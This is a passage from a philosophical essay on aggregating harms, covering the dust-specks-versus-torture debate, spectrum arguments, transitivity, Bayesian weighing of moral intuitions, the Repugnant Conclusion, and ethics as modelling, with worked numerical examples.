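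Bentham's Bulldog's essay of March 2026 applies the argument to numbers of people. If boiling one person in water at 200 degrees is torture, then putting 100 people in water at 199.99 degrees is surely worse, and putting 10,000 people in water at 199.98 degrees is worse again. After 9,000 such steps, 10^18,000 people are in water 90 degrees cooler, which we can suppose is only mildly uncomfortable. The observable universe could not hold that many people, but the number is negligible compared with 3^^^3. MacIver, in *Large scale utilitarianism and dust motes*, reaches the same conclusion by varying the probability of suffering instead of its intensity.

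The early steps in the chain are easy to judge, but the later ones involve numbers that nobody can imagine. Halfway along, the comparison is between 10^9,000 people and 10^9,002 people in very slightly cooler water. Anyone who accepts this step does so because of a principle that seemed right for one person and 100 people. Defenders of the spectrum argument are extending an exchange rate between the number of people and the temperature of the water beyond familiar cases, whereas Pummer extends a verdict.

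They do have a reason to think that the exchange rate stays the same, since one person's pain seems no less bad when strangers far away are also in pain. Philosophers call this kind of independence separability. If separability holds, and 100 people in slightly cooler water is worse than one person in hotter water, then every such replacement makes things worse, however many other people are suffering. Pummer's series has no comparable support, only the six verdicts, which believers in additive aggregation share.

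### What a separate cap for each harm implies

If the badness of specks approaches a limit as their number grows, as Larry D'Anna suggested, the chain breaks. In the 2008 thread, a commenter using the name Unknown showed that D'Anna would then have to accept other consequences.

Unknown supposed that the badness of dust specks approaches a limit of 10 units as their number grows, and that 50 years of torture for one person has a badness of 10,000. The limit for 49-year tortures must be higher than 10,000, or it would be better to torture a trillion people for 49 years than one person for 50. Unknown set it at 1,000,000. As the harm becomes gradually milder, from 49 years of torture down to a speck, the limit falls from 1,000,000 to 10, so it must pass 10,000 at some point.

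In Unknown's example, this happens with stubbed toes. As the number of toe pains grows, their total badness approaches 9,999.9999 if each lasts 3.27 seconds and 10,000.0001 if each lasts 3.28 seconds. So enough of the longer pains would be worse than the torture, but no number of the shorter ones would be. Unknown's figures are arbitrary, but changing them only moves the break to another harm.

Unknown went on to call the stubbed toe that crosses the line "infinitely bad", which is an exaggeration. With the capped formula used earlier for lives saved, and a badness of about 1 for the first toe, the 184,207th toe pain of 3.28 seconds takes the total past 10,000 but adds only about a hundred-millionth as much badness as the first. It is hard to believe, though, that these 184,207 pains are together worse than any number of pains that end a hundredth of a second sooner.

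A single cap on total badness would avoid this break, but it wouldn't protect the verdict that torture is worse. If one adds up all the harms and then compresses the sum so that it never passes a limit, a larger sum still gives a larger result, so enough specks still outrank the torture. Bounded utility is therefore not enough for D'Anna, who needs a separate, lower limit for specks.

Limiting how bad a long pain can be leads to a similar problem. Pummer describes an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Suppose that a coin toss will decide whether you die at once or after many years of pain. Someone offers you a candy bar if the toss results in immediate death, but in return the pain would last vastly longer if it goes the other way. Hardly anyone would accept. But if the badness of pain approaches a limit as the pain goes on, and the original period is long enough, the extra years add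 less badness than the candy bar adds pleasure, so you should accept.

Mitchell, the critic of additive aggregation in the 2008 thread, replied to Unknown that a difficult boundary case does not yet refute a rule of thumb. Someone who is sure about specks and torture may need time to work out what to say about stubbed toes. That is fair, but as long as each harm has its own limit and the limits fall gradually, more thought could only move the break or make it less precise.

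### Giving up transitivity or precision

Temkin responds by questioning transitivity. Someone who rejects it can accept every step of the chain and still hold that torture is worse than any amount of hangnail pain. Temkin argues that spectrum arguments give us strong reason to reject transitivity, but he also sees strong reason to keep it and does not say which is stronger. He argues that how good an outcome is may depend on the alternative it is compared with, which would allow transitivity to fail.

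Bentham's Bulldog defends transitivity with a money pump argument, in which someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A pays a penny for each exchange and ends up where they started, three cents poorer. Bentham's Bulldog admits that decision theorists have found ways to avoid such trades, and Pummer thinks that betting arguments for transitivity fail.

Pummer objects that giving up transitivity leaves much of the problem in place. Without assuming transitivity, he compares each pain with the original two years of torture, rather than with its neighbour, and asks whether the pain would be worse than the torture if it lasted long enough. For pain as intense as the torture the answer is yes, because three years of torture are worse than two. If the answer for hangnail pain is no, it must change between two pains whose intensities barely differ.

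Pummer calls this abrupt change hypersensitivity. People who reject transitivity usually do so because they think enough extra duration can always make up for a slight drop in intensity. But they must then say that the extra duration makes up for the drop when they compare the two pains directly, but not when they compare each pain with the torture. He concludes that the spectrum argument gives at most a weak reason to reject transitivity.

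The new version of the argument resembles the paradox of the heap, or sorites. If removing one hair never makes a person bald, someone with a single hair is not bald. Everybody rejects that conclusion, and it may seem that we should reject the conclusion about hangnails too. Pummer points out that arguably nobody who understands the word "bald" could accept that a person with one hair is not bald, but many people who understand "worse" accept that enough hangnails are worse than torture.

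One can also block the chain by denying that the comparisons are precise. Pummer attributes versions of this idea to Parfit, who wrote of imprecision, and to the philosopher Ruth Chang, who uses the term "parity" for items that are comparable even though neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Two careers may be on a par, for example, and a slightly higher salary in one need not make it better than the other. If two neighbouring pains in the sequence are on a par however long the milder one lasts, the milder one is never worse, and Tradeoffs is false.

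This reply also gives up representing how bad each outcome is with a single number. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so they cannot represent parity. Pummer finds the reply only slightly more plausible than the view that the milder pain is always better. It still implies that making a pain barely perceptibly milder but a trillion times longer might not make it worse.

### The exchange of March 2026

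Most serious replies to Bentham's Bulldog proposed a threshold, a level of pain so different from milder pain that no amount of milder pain could outweigh it. Bentham's Bulldog answered several of them two days later in *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks*.

Avi Parrack objected to the assumption that small changes have small effects. If one repeatedly warms a thimble of water slightly and adds 100,000 times as many molecules, each step seems to leave more water in the thimble, but eventually the water boils away. The author replied that water boils because heat sets off a physical process at a certain temperature, and that badness has no such mechanism, so a large change in badness should not depend on a tiny change in pain.

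This reply is too quick. Pain depends on the nervous system, so a tiny change in temperature could in principle cause a large change in what a person feels. But then the two neighbouring pains would not be nearly alike, and the chain could continue if intermediate pains were added between them. A threshold can stop the argument only if no intermediate pains are possible, or if two pains that feel almost the same differ enormously in badness.

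A commenter called Elif defended a physical threshold on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a copy of the essay appeared. Elif proposed five levels of pain, from discomfort people can ignore to agony that leaves them unable to think, and argued that no amount of pain at one level outweighs any pain at the next. As evidence, Elif cited heat receptors in the skin that activate at about 44°C. But on Elif's scale, 44°C separates pain people can ignore from pain they can manage, and the worst level begins at about 53°C. The receptors are therefore evidence of a threshold at the mild end of the scale, far from the agony the argument is about.

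Another commenter asked Elif to suppose that a minute in water at 53°C separates the two worst levels. In one option, there is a 1 in 10^100 chance that one person has a hand in the water for 60.1 seconds. In the other, it is certain that all eight billion people on Earth have a hand in it for 59.9 seconds. If the higher level always takes priority, it is better to let everybody suffer. Elif replied, "Still thinking about it," and asked in turn whether the commenter would prefer ten minutes of unbearable agony to an endless series of lives with mild discomfort. The commenter chose the agony, provided that those lives were slightly worse than nothing.

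Raph, a reader of the original essay, suggested that the threshold lies where pain becomes unbearable and the sufferer would do anything to make it stop. A threshold there would mark a difference that matters to the person in pain. The author answered that the point at which someone gives in may depend on trivial things, such as the colour of the light in the room. Changing the colour could then push someone over the threshold, and that could be worse than torturing vastly more people just below it.

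Raph also pointed out that people can reject the chain without believing that one severe pain is worse than any number of slightly milder ones. They can believe instead that some large number of severe pains is worse than any number of the milder ones. In Unknown's stubbed-toe example, one pain of 3.28 seconds is not worse than three of 3.27 seconds, but 184,207 pains of 3.28 seconds are worse than any number of the shorter ones. The author accepted the distinction but objected that this weaker view violates separability, because whether it is worse to replace one pain with many milder ones would depend on how many people are already in pain elsewhere.

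Ibrahim Dagher defends a separate limit for each kind of pain, though he gives the additive view a probability of about 40%. Separability is also the main difficulty for his position. If tortures have a limit too, enough of them in distant galaxies would make further tortures on Earth hardly bad. Dagher replied that the later specks might be just as bad as the first if the scale of value is not linear. He conceded that this brings his position closer to the view that torture is infinitely bad.

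Two of the essay's other arguments are weaker than the chain. One is that infinitely many mild pains must be infinitely bad, while a single torture is only finitely bad. But anyone who believes in a limit denies that the mild pains are infinitely bad, and the essay answers them only by appealing to separability again.

The other argument is that principles deserve more trust than verdicts about single cases. If our intuitions are right 90% of the time, a true principle that covers 100 cases will seem wrong in about ten of them, so one apparent counterexample is no surprise. However, a false principle that fails only for enormous numbers would also seem right in almost every case people have considered. We cannot use the 90% rule to tell which kind of principle we have, because nearly all the cases people check lie within the calibrated range.

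### How doubt accumulates along a chain

Even people who find every step of a spectrum argument convincing may reasonably doubt its conclusion. Suppose a chain has 100 steps and someone is 99% sure of each one. Their confidence that all 100 are right should depend on how the possible errors are related.

| How the errors are related | Chance that all 100 steps are right |
|---|---|
| Each step is right or wrong independently | 37% |
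| The steps are all right or all wrong together | 99% |
| No more than one step can be wrong | 0% |

The 37% figure is 0.99 to the power of 100, which treats the steps as independent. That is a poor assumption, because people accept all the steps for the same reason. If the steps are instances of one principle that holds at every point or at none, a person should be as sure of the whole chain, however long it is, as they are of the principle.

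Believers in a threshold think the errors are related in the opposite way. In their view, exactly one step is wrong, but they don't know which. They can be 99% sure of each of the 100 steps and still be certain that the chain fails, just as someone can be 99% sure that each of 100 lottery tickets will lose while knowing that one will win.

For the same reason, smaller steps do not automatically make the argument stronger. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that the chain breaks at exactly one step, but has no idea which. They should be 99.6% sure of each step if there are 100, and 99.996% sure if there are 9,000, as in the water example. In both cases, the chance that the whole chain holds is 60%.

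Pummer mentions a version that replaces only a hundredth of the more intense pain at a time, and the same calculation applies. Smaller steps help the argument only if thinking about them makes a person doubt that there could be a break at all. Bentham's Bulldog hopes for this effect when asking whether a hundredth of a degree could matter so much.

Shared errors help the chain, because they leave it fewer separate ways to fail, but they weaken Pummer's extrapolation. His six verdicts all come from the same people, who judge nearly the same case each time. A bias that affects one verdict probably affects the others, so six verdicts are hardly better evidence than one.

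Someone who accepts transitivity and is 95% sure that no number of specks is worse than torture can be at most 5% sure that every step in the chain is right. They may still be about 99% sure of each of 100 steps, if they think one is wrong but cannot say which. These beliefs are consistent, but the person needs some reason to be 95% sure. Pummer's series cannot provide one, because someone who believes in additive aggregation would have given the same six answers.

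## How much a wrong answer at the extremes counts against a model

Many people reject additive aggregation because of one judgement, that no number of dust specks could be as bad as 50 years of torture. How much this judgement should count against the theory depends on how often people get such cases wrong. Similarly, when a curve misses some measurements, either the curve or the measurements may be wrong.

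### Moral theories as curves

In *Why Health Is Not Special*, an essay on medical ethics, the economist Robin Hanson (2002) treats moral intuitions as data points and sets of moral principles as curves. Because intuitions can be mistaken, he pairs each curve with an error process, which describes how judgements depart from the truth. The best pair is the one with the greatest product of prior and likelihood. The prior is how probable the pair seemed before anyone considered the judgements, and the likelihood is the probability that people would judge as they did if the pair were correct.

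Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, develops this approach and insists that it is more than an analogy. He illustrates overfitting with a sixth-degree polynomial that passes through every data point but would usually predict new points worse than a straight line. Underfitting is the opposite mistake of choosing the simplest curve and ignoring the data.

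The rescue director's answers show why fit should matter less to someone who expects more error. She answered 5, 11 and 48, whereas the straight line predicts 5, 10 and 50. The squares of its misses add up to 5, and those of the capped formula with *K* at 625, which comes closer, add up to about 1.17. If her errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, her answers favour the capped formula by a factor of

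e^((5 − 1.17) / (2σ²))

| Standard deviation of her errors | How strongly her answers favour the capped formula |
|---|---|
| 1 life | 6.8 to 1 |
| 2 lives | 1.6 to 1 |
| 5 lives | 1.08 to 1 |

Someone who initially thought the straight line ten times as probable as the capped formula would still prefer it in every row. The capped formula also deserves a low prior because I picked 625 to match her answers. Someone who expected a cap before seeing those answers would have had to divide that probability among many values of *K*, most of which fit less well.

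Beckstead describes the two limits of this effect. A scientist whose observations came from God could reject any curve that missed even one of them, while a scientist whose instrument always showed 6 would have to rely entirely on the prior.

The prior includes background knowledge, hunches and general standards such as a preference for simplicity. Hanson points out that people with the same intuitions can therefore settle on different theories. Those who expect large errors in their intuitions will stay close to the principles they started with, while those who expect little error will stay close to their intuitions. Hanson thinks that expecting more error should push people towards simpler principles, which "might, but need not" mean utilitarianism. He adds that even a complicated curve looks simple where it crosses a region of suspect data. But that curve has good data on both sides of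 the region, whereas a curve extended to 3^^^3 people has good data only at the near end.

Beckstead mentions that Thomas Nagel and Larry Temkin doubt that simplicity is a sign of truth in ethics. Someone who shares their doubts can still use the method, but distrusting intuitions about large numbers will leave them undecided about those cases, with no reason to prefer the straight line.

### The arithmetic of a counterexample

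Suppose additive aggregation has one rival, which implies the intuitive verdict that the torture is worse than the specks, and the two theories have the same implications about everything else. Suppose also that judgements of this kind are right 60% of the time, whichever answer is true. The probability that people judge the torture worse is then 60% if the rival is true and 40% if additive aggregation is true, so their judgement multiplies the odds in favour of the rival by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

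Further judgements multiply the odds again only if their errors are independent. The last column of the table is calculated from prior odds of 10 to 1 in favour of additive aggregation.

| Judgements for the rival | Shift towards the rival | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One, right 60% of the time | 1.5 to 1 | 6.7 to 1 for additive aggregation |
| Five, each right 60% of the time, with independent errors | 7.6 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 for additive aggregation |
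| Five, each right 60% of the time, all right or all wrong together | 1.5 to 1 | 6.7 to 1 for additive aggregation |
| One, right 95% of the time | 19 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 for the rival |

One judgement that is right 95% of the time is stronger evidence than five independent judgements that are each right 60% of the time. A critic of a well-supported theory should therefore look for a case that people judge very reliably, even if it is less dramatic than the dust-speck case.

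Most real judgements are neither fully independent nor bound to be wrong together, but even a small chance of a shared bias limits what they can establish. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some bias would make everybody call the torture worse, whatever the truth. If additive aggregation is true, there is still at least a 10% chance that everybody will judge against it. If the rival is true, that chance is at most 100%. Unanimous judgements against additive aggregation therefore cannot shift the odds towards the rival by more than a factor of 10, however many people and cases are involved.

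### Missing a whole stretch of the curve

Beckstead says he has seen philosophers reject the utilitarian theory of value mainly because they felt that no number of headaches could be worse than a death. He compares this to throwing out a curve that fits most of the data because it misses a few points. A critic can reply that the theory misses far more than a few points. People will keep judging against additive aggregation if the number of headaches changes, or if the headaches are replaced with hangnails, specks or licks of a lollipop. The theory then seems to miss a whole range of the data, which would be strong evidence against it if each judgement had its own source of error.

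Beckstead answers with an example about two compasses. The first is off by up to 90 degrees, but it is as likely to err to the left as to the right, so anyone who reads it often enough can find north. The second is set to point, with some random variation, in the direction of a single reading from the first. It is better than nothing, but repeated readings of it will converge on that direction, not on north. If our judgements about specks, hangnails and headaches share a source of error, we learn little more from a hundred of them than from one.

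This reply works only if the judgements share an error. The experiments on number judgement make that plausible, because people barely responded to the number of birds and often misplaced a million on a number line. But none of them tested judgements about torture, and in the refugee studies the direction of the bias changed between experiments.

Even if the reply works, it does not support the verdict that the specks are worse, because showing that a judgement is unreliable gives no reason to believe its opposite. Anyone who discards all judgements about large numbers must rely on the prior and on ordinary cases, and many curves fit the ordinary cases. The belief that each additional person counts the same may also be mistaken, and that single error would affect every large-number case. Beckstead regards judgements about both principles and cases as less reliable than most people believe.

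He thinks several different kinds of counterexample are much stronger evidence against a theory than many versions of one, presumably because their errors are less likely to have a common cause. He also names three features that make a single counterexample stronger: the theory's implication is very different from what its authors intended, the case is unlike those they considered when building it, and people have firm opinions about the case because it is ordinary or resembles something ordinary.

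Derek Parfit's objection to average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average well-being, has all three. Suppose Hell One contains ten people whose lives each have a value of −10, and Hell Two contains the same ten plus 90 people at −9. The average in Hell Two is −9.1, so average utilitarianism ranks it as better, although the only difference is 90 more people in misery. Beckstead suggests that the theory attracted people who felt that quality matters more than quantity but were thinking mainly of happy lives. Nearly everyone is sure that adding miserable people makes things worse, if nothing else changes.

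Rabin's objection to using diminishing marginal utility to explain caution about small bets is similarly strong. Economists did not intend their functions to imply that people would turn down an even chance of winning $12 million or losing $2,000. This bet is far larger than those the functions were meant to explain, and almost everyone knows what they would do if offered it.

The dust-speck case is weaker. It is unlike the cases that lead people to accept additive aggregation, but a case involving 3^^^3 people is not ordinary in any way. Defenders such as Yudkowsky see exactly what the principle implies and still accept it, so the verdict is not an accident of careless wording.

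### Refuting a principle or doubting the counterexample

In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers describes a more traditional view, on which ethicists look for moral laws that hold without exception. Powers quotes the philosopher Gideon Rosen, who writes that if a proposed principle has counterexamples, "it's back to the drawing board". This is logically correct, because a universal principle with one real exception is false, however many other cases it gets right.

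Beckstead accepts that a theory cannot be more probable than a verdict it implies. Someone whose judgement is right 60% of the time, and who judges the torture worse, can still be more than 40% sure of additive aggregation, because they should be 60% sure that the torture is worse only if they have no other evidence. In the example above, one such judgement reduced the odds on additive aggregation from 10 to 1 (91%) to 6.7 to 1 (87%), which leaves only a 13% probability that the torture is worse. The theory is still no more probable than its implication that the torture is not worse, because the theory's other support makes that implication much more probable too.

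The two views agree if people are certain of the exception, since a Bayesian would also give up the theory. They conflict when a theory does well elsewhere and people have a strong but fallible sense that it gets one case wrong. The traditional procedure is to revise the theory, while a Bayesian may keep it and conclude that the judgement is probably mistaken.

Powers worries about ethicists revising a principle every time it conflicts with a judgement. A defender of additive aggregation could add the exception that mild pains never outweigh torture, then another for stubbed toes that hurt for 3.28 seconds, and so on. Each exception improves the fit, but if any pattern of judgements could be fitted this way, the fit is no evidence for the principle. Such a principle is also likely to predict new cases badly, and nobody could use it to discover that one of the original judgements was wrong.

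Powers illustrates this with Immanuel Kant, who held that we must always treat the humanity in every person as an end. Kant also believed that husbands are superior to wives, which this principle does not imply. Adding this belief to the principle would have made it fit the views of people around him, but it would also have made the principle imply that treating women unequally in public life, pay and much else was acceptable. If he had followed the simpler principle consistently, he would have had a reason to doubt his judgement about marriage.

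Scientists often guard against overfitting by testing a model on data they held back when fitting it. Powers doubts that ethicists have enough good data to do this. It is also hard to tell when a moral model has failed, because nobody can observe whether diverting a trolley was right the way a forecaster who predicted clouds can see that the sky is clear. Powers would use simplicity only to break ties between otherwise equally good models, which gives it less weight than many Bayesians would.

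Powers recommends paying most attention to cases that a simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation. "Harm one person to save many" generates the standard trolley cases. The philosopher Frances Kamm devised others in which a trolley and a deadly tractor both threaten the same five people, and the way the tractor stops is supposed to matter. Powers thinks an odd answer about the tractor may not be a reason to revise a model.

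The dust-speck case is harder to dismiss as contrived. The template "one person suffers a great harm, or *n* people each suffer a small one" produces it when *n* is very large, just as easily as it produces a case with ten people. If we should give the dust-speck case little weight, the reason is that our judgement about it is unreliable.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

Total utilitarianism ranks populations by the sum of their well-being. On a scale where an excellent life scores 100, a life barely worth living scores 1, and zero is neutral, ten billion excellent lives add up to one trillion, and two trillion lives barely worth living add up to two trillion. The theory therefore implies that the larger population is better. Philosophers have spent decades trying to avoid this result, known as the Repugnant Conclusion, and many have taken it as a reason to reject total utilitarianism.

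But principles that seem more modest have the same implication. Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, cite a 1989 theorem by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng that uses two such principles. Mere Addition holds that adding lives worth living does not make a population worse. Non-Antiegalitarianism holds that making the same people equally well off, with a higher total wellbeing, is better.

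Suppose ten billion people have a welfare of 100, and ten trillion people with a welfare of 1 are added. Mere Addition implies that the result is no worse. Total welfare is now 11 trillion, shared very unequally among 10.01 trillion people. If everyone had 1.1 instead, welfare would be equal and the total would rise slightly to 11.011 trillion. Non-Antiegalitarianism implies that this is better. If "better" is transitive, a population of 10.01 trillion people at 1.1 is better than the original ten billion at 100.

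The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius later proved further impossibility theorems, each showing that no ranking of populations can satisfy all of a certain set of plausible conditions. According to Spears and Budolfson, the usual lesson was that a theory can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion only by implying something worse.

These theorems also limit how confident anyone can be in the judgements involved. If transitivity holds, Ng's two principles, Mere Addition and Non-Antiegalitarianism, cannot both be true if the Repugnant Conclusion is false. The probabilities of the three claims can therefore add up to at most 200%, an average of 67% each. Someone who is 95% sure that the Repugnant Conclusion is false has at most 105% left for the two principles, or 52.5% each if they find them equally plausible. Beckstead describes developing a theory of population ethics as mostly "damage control", and expects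 any satisfactory theory to require major revisions to what we believe.

### Failures that every theory shares

Spears and Budolfson argue that no plausible theory really avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Earlier definitions of it compared two populations with nobody else in existence. Real choices always leave some people unaffected, including everyone who has already died, so they allow both options to include the same unaffected people.

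In one example, there are already ten people whose lives are each worth −10 units. We can add either ten people at 9 or 10,000 people at a millionth of a unit each.

| Option | Total well-being | Average well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Add 10 people at 9 | −10 | −0.5 |
| Add 10,000 people at 0.000001 | −99.99 | −0.01 |

Average utilitarianism, supposedly the safer theory, favours the 10,000 lives barely worth living over the ten good lives, because they do more to dilute the misery of the first ten people. Total utilitarianism favours the ten good lives.

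Spears and Budolfson prove that a very wide range of rankings sometimes put adding many terrible lives, along with enough lives barely worth living, above adding wonderful lives. Their main theorem covers every ranking that is complete and transitive, does not depend on who has which life, and satisfies a sensible assumption about lives worth living. It also requires that the well-being of any fixed group make almost no difference to the overall evaluation once enough other people share some other level of well-being.

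Some theories escape this theorem. One is maximin, which judges a population by its worst-off member. Spears and Budolfson include such theories by widening the definition to cover tiny benefits for people who exist in either case. For example, maximin recommends raising one person from −1,000 to −999.99 even if this means that a million others have lives at −500 instead of 100.

Spears and Budolfson conclude that if every plausible theory has repugnant implications, such implications cannot disqualify any particular theory. A judgement that is equally improbable under every theory does not change the odds between them. *Puzzles for everyone*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises a similar mistake in decision theory. The writer Erik Hoel had cited a paper on unlikely but enormous payoffs as evidence that utilitarianism handles extreme cases badly, although the paper's theorem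 was about every theory of uncertain prospects.

A joint statement by 29 philosophers and economists, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), is more cautious. Its signatories, who include Ng, Broome, Beckstead, Spears and Budolfson, agree that implying the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough to make a theory inadequate. Many of them have worked together and they know the same theorems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 29 independent judgements would be. The statement still allows the Repugnant Conclusion to count against a theory to some degree. Another signatory, Susumu Cato, co-authored *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (2021), which describes avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion as a well-established aim.

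Defenders of average utilitarianism can reply that their theory still gives the intuitive answer in Parfit's original case. A reader makes this point in *Spears and Budolfson repugnant conclusions*, a forum discussion of the paper. The paper's argument needs the premise that a result that is repugnant when nobody else exists is just as repugnant when there are unaffected people in the background. Total utilitarians will find this obvious, because they think unaffected people make no difference. On an average view they do make a difference, and in the example the misery of the first ten explains the choice. Still, every choice anyone will ever make has people in the background, so it counts for little that the theory avoids the repugnant conclusion when there are none.

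Another reply is that theories can share a failure without being equally bad. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that if happiness can make up for suffering, lives barely worth living may all contain unbearable suffering, outweighed by slightly more bliss. A theory on which bliss cannot make up for such suffering avoids this version of the result. If one theory's failures are worse or more frequent than another's, they can still make it less likely relative to the other. I think this is the best reply, but it relies on people's judgements of how bad different extreme outcomes are, and judgements of that kind are in doubt.

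Some philosophers favour variable-value views, a compromise that behaves like total utilitarianism in small populations and average utilitarianism in large ones. In *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, Spears and Stefánsson (2021) test such views against plausible estimates of how many people have lived and how well off they were, while assuming a very weak form of Mere Addition. A later version, *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, reports that two leading views then become nearly the same as total utilitarianism. A variable-value view multiplies average well-being by a number that grows ever more slowly with population size. In a population that already includes more than 100 billion people, adding a life below the average lowers that average. For the addition not to make things worse, the multiplier must still be growing almost in proportion to the population,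 as it does under total utilitarianism. As in Rabin's method, a seemingly harmless assumption about one small change determines most of the curve.

### Success at extreme values

The respondent in the LessWrong exchange claimed that it is generally a good sign when a model holds for extreme values. To know that a formula holds for 3^^^3 lives, we need something to compare its answer with, because the linear, logarithmic and capped formulas all give a number.

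A model's answer in an extreme case can be compared with people's judgement about the same case. If that judgement is right 60% of the time, agreeing with it shifts the odds towards a theory only by a factor of 1.5, and disagreeing shifts them away by the same factor. A defender of additive aggregation who dismisses intuitions about the specks as worthless cannot then count agreement with similar intuitions as support. The commenter who replied that the torture verdict was a bad sign for the model also relied on the intuition, without giving a reason to think it reliable.

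Agreement is also weaker evidence for a theory when someone designed the theory to produce it. Larry D'Anna's asymptote gives the intuitive verdict on the specks, but he proposed it to defend that verdict. Even a formula fitted to other cases can agree at the extreme and be badly wrong at less extreme values. If we apply the capped formula with *K* at 625 to specks, the torture is worse than any number of them, but hardly anyone would believe what the same formula implies about the director's choices between rescues.

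A useful check would have to come from judgements whose errors have a different source. One such judgement, at ten billion lives, is the earlier choice between a coin toss to save everybody and a sure rescue of one million people chosen by lot. We can see that any one of the ten billion would want the coin toss without having to imagine them all. The straight line also favours the coin toss, but the capped formula with *K* at one million does not. This is some evidence for the straight line well beyond the director's 100 lives, unless it is reasonable to be more cautious on behalf of a group than its members are for themselves.

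The same method fails for the dust specks. If the person to be tortured were chosen by lot from the 3^^^3 people, each of them would have to compare the certainty of a speck with a 1 in 3^^^3 chance of 50 years of torture. They would no longer need to imagine an enormous number of people, but they would need a reliable sense of a probability just as far outside anyone's experience.

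## Whether a model need only be accurate at human scale

Someone who wants a utility function only for real decisions may not care what it implies about 3^^^3 people. In the LessWrong exchange, the New Orleans commenter declined to answer the dust-speck question for this reason. Physicists and engineers treat one of their most familiar formulas the same way.

### Where Newton's formula fails

An object of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has kinetic energy, the energy of its motion. Newtonian mechanics and special relativity give different formulas for it, in which *c* is the speed of light:

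Newton: ½mv²

Relativity: mc²(1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1)

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Relativistic energy divided by Newton's figure |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.00000075 |
| 0.1 | 1.0076 |
| 0.5 | 1.24 |
| 0.9 | 3.20 |
| 0.99 | 12.4 |

At a thousandth of light speed, which is about 300 kilometres a second and faster than any spacecraft has flown, Newton's figure for kinetic energy is wrong by less than one part in a million. At nine tenths of light speed, it is too low by a factor of about 3.2. People still use the formula for trains because measurements of slow objects support it, and its failure at high speeds doesn't change those measurements.

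A defender of the straight line fitted to the rescue director's answers can argue in the same way. Her answers support the line for up to 100 lives, even if it gives an absurd value at 3^^^3. The respondent in the LessWrong exchange called it a good sign when a model holds for extreme values, but Newton's formula is an excellent guide to slow objects even though it fails at extreme speeds.

The respondent was right, though, that a function which fails at the extreme is only an approximation. At speeds well below that of light, Newton's formula for kinetic energy gives a figure that is too low by a fraction of about ¾(v/c)². This does no harm, because we can calculate the error from relativity. An engineer who can tolerate an error of 1% can work out that Newton's formula is accurate enough up to about 11% of the speed of light.

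Ethics has no agreed deeper theory to show where a straight-line value for lives stops being accurate. If the capped formula is true, the straight line overstates the value of *N* lives by a fraction of about N/(2K). *K* then sets the scale at which the line becomes inaccurate, as light speed does for Newtonian mechanics. The line is accurate to within 1% up to 20,000 lives if *K* is one million, and up to 20 million if *K* is one billion. If the straight line is the true formula, it is accurate for any number of lives.

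Physicists had no deeper theory in 1890 either, and they were right to trust Newton's formula for the objects they had measured. Lacking a deeper theory is therefore a reason to doubt how far a function works outside its calibrated range, but not a reason to distrust it inside that range. A physicist of 1890 who applied the formula at nine tenths of light speed would have been confident in a wrong answer. Later physicists could find the mistake by measuring fast electrons, but nobody can check a utility function this way, because nobody can measure the value of ten billion lives.

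### Ethics as modelling

Some philosophers think ethicists should handle such limits as scientists do. Roussos (2022) argues in *Modelling in Normative Ethics* that we can usefully see much work in ethics as modelling. A modeller builds an idealised, or deliberately simplified, model and studies it in place of the real thing.

His opening example is a formula for the fish in a pond:

next month's N = 4N(1 − N)

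Here *N* is the number of fish as a share of what the pond can support. The formula ignores fishing and the differences between fish. It predicts that a pond at 10% of its capacity will be at 36% a month later, and that a pond overstocked to 120% will be at minus 96%. The second prediction is impossible, but nobody would stop using the formula for ponds below capacity because of it.

Roussos argues that a model's purpose and simplifications set a domain outside which nobody should expect it to work well. He takes an example from the philosopher Paul Teller. Scientists who study waves represent water as a continuous substance, while those who study how ink spreads through water represent it as separate particles. The models contradict each other, but scientists keep both because each works well for its own purpose.

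So a case outside a model's domain is not a counterexample. A rough ramp, for example, does not refute a model of frictionless ramps. A critic has to show that the model fails at its intended purpose, or produce a better model. By this standard, the dust-speck case does not count against a rule for rescues of up to 100 people. But a service that sometimes rescues 1,000 people could not use this defence for the capped formula with *K* at 625, because the formula goes wrong in choices the service might face.

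Utility theory also contains simplifications. The philosopher Mark Colyvan argued in 2013 that people justify the idealisations in normative models, which guide action, in much the same way as those in descriptive models. Beck and Jahn (2021), in *Normative Models and Their Success*, adopt his distinction between normative idealisations, which describe how people ought to be, and descriptive idealisations, which are false statements about people that make a model easier to handle. They think transitivity is the only von Neumann–Morgenstern condition that can confidently be called normative. They count continuity as descriptive, and completeness too in most applications.

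If they are right, completeness is convenient but not required, so the director need not have any preferences about gambles on 3^^^3 lives. The utility the theorem assigns to 3^^^3 lives could then be what Roussos calls an artefact, a feature of a model that corresponds to nothing in what the model represents.

Beck and Jahn also ask why anyone should follow a model that contains falsehoods. Their tentative answer is that the model extends a pattern in verdicts people are sure of to cases where they are unsure. This gives people a fairly weak reason to accept the new verdict. The director could use her straight line this way for 37 lives. At ten billion lives, the linear, logarithmic and capped formulas all extend the pattern in her answers, but their recommendations conflict. Beck and Jahn leave open what to do when models conflict, and whether a model can ever override a firm verdict. Defenders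 of additive aggregation ask readers who feel sure that the torture is worse to accept such an override.

Bykvist and Roussos (2025), in *A plea for modelling in ethics*, recommend using modelling alongside other methods. They describe models as more local and less ambitious than theories, and they think a shared model can help the two sides of a deadlocked dispute find the source of their disagreement. For example, Yudkowsky and Larry D'Anna could accept the same curve for the first thousand specks and see that they disagree about whether it levels off later.

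### Population ethics without a complete theory

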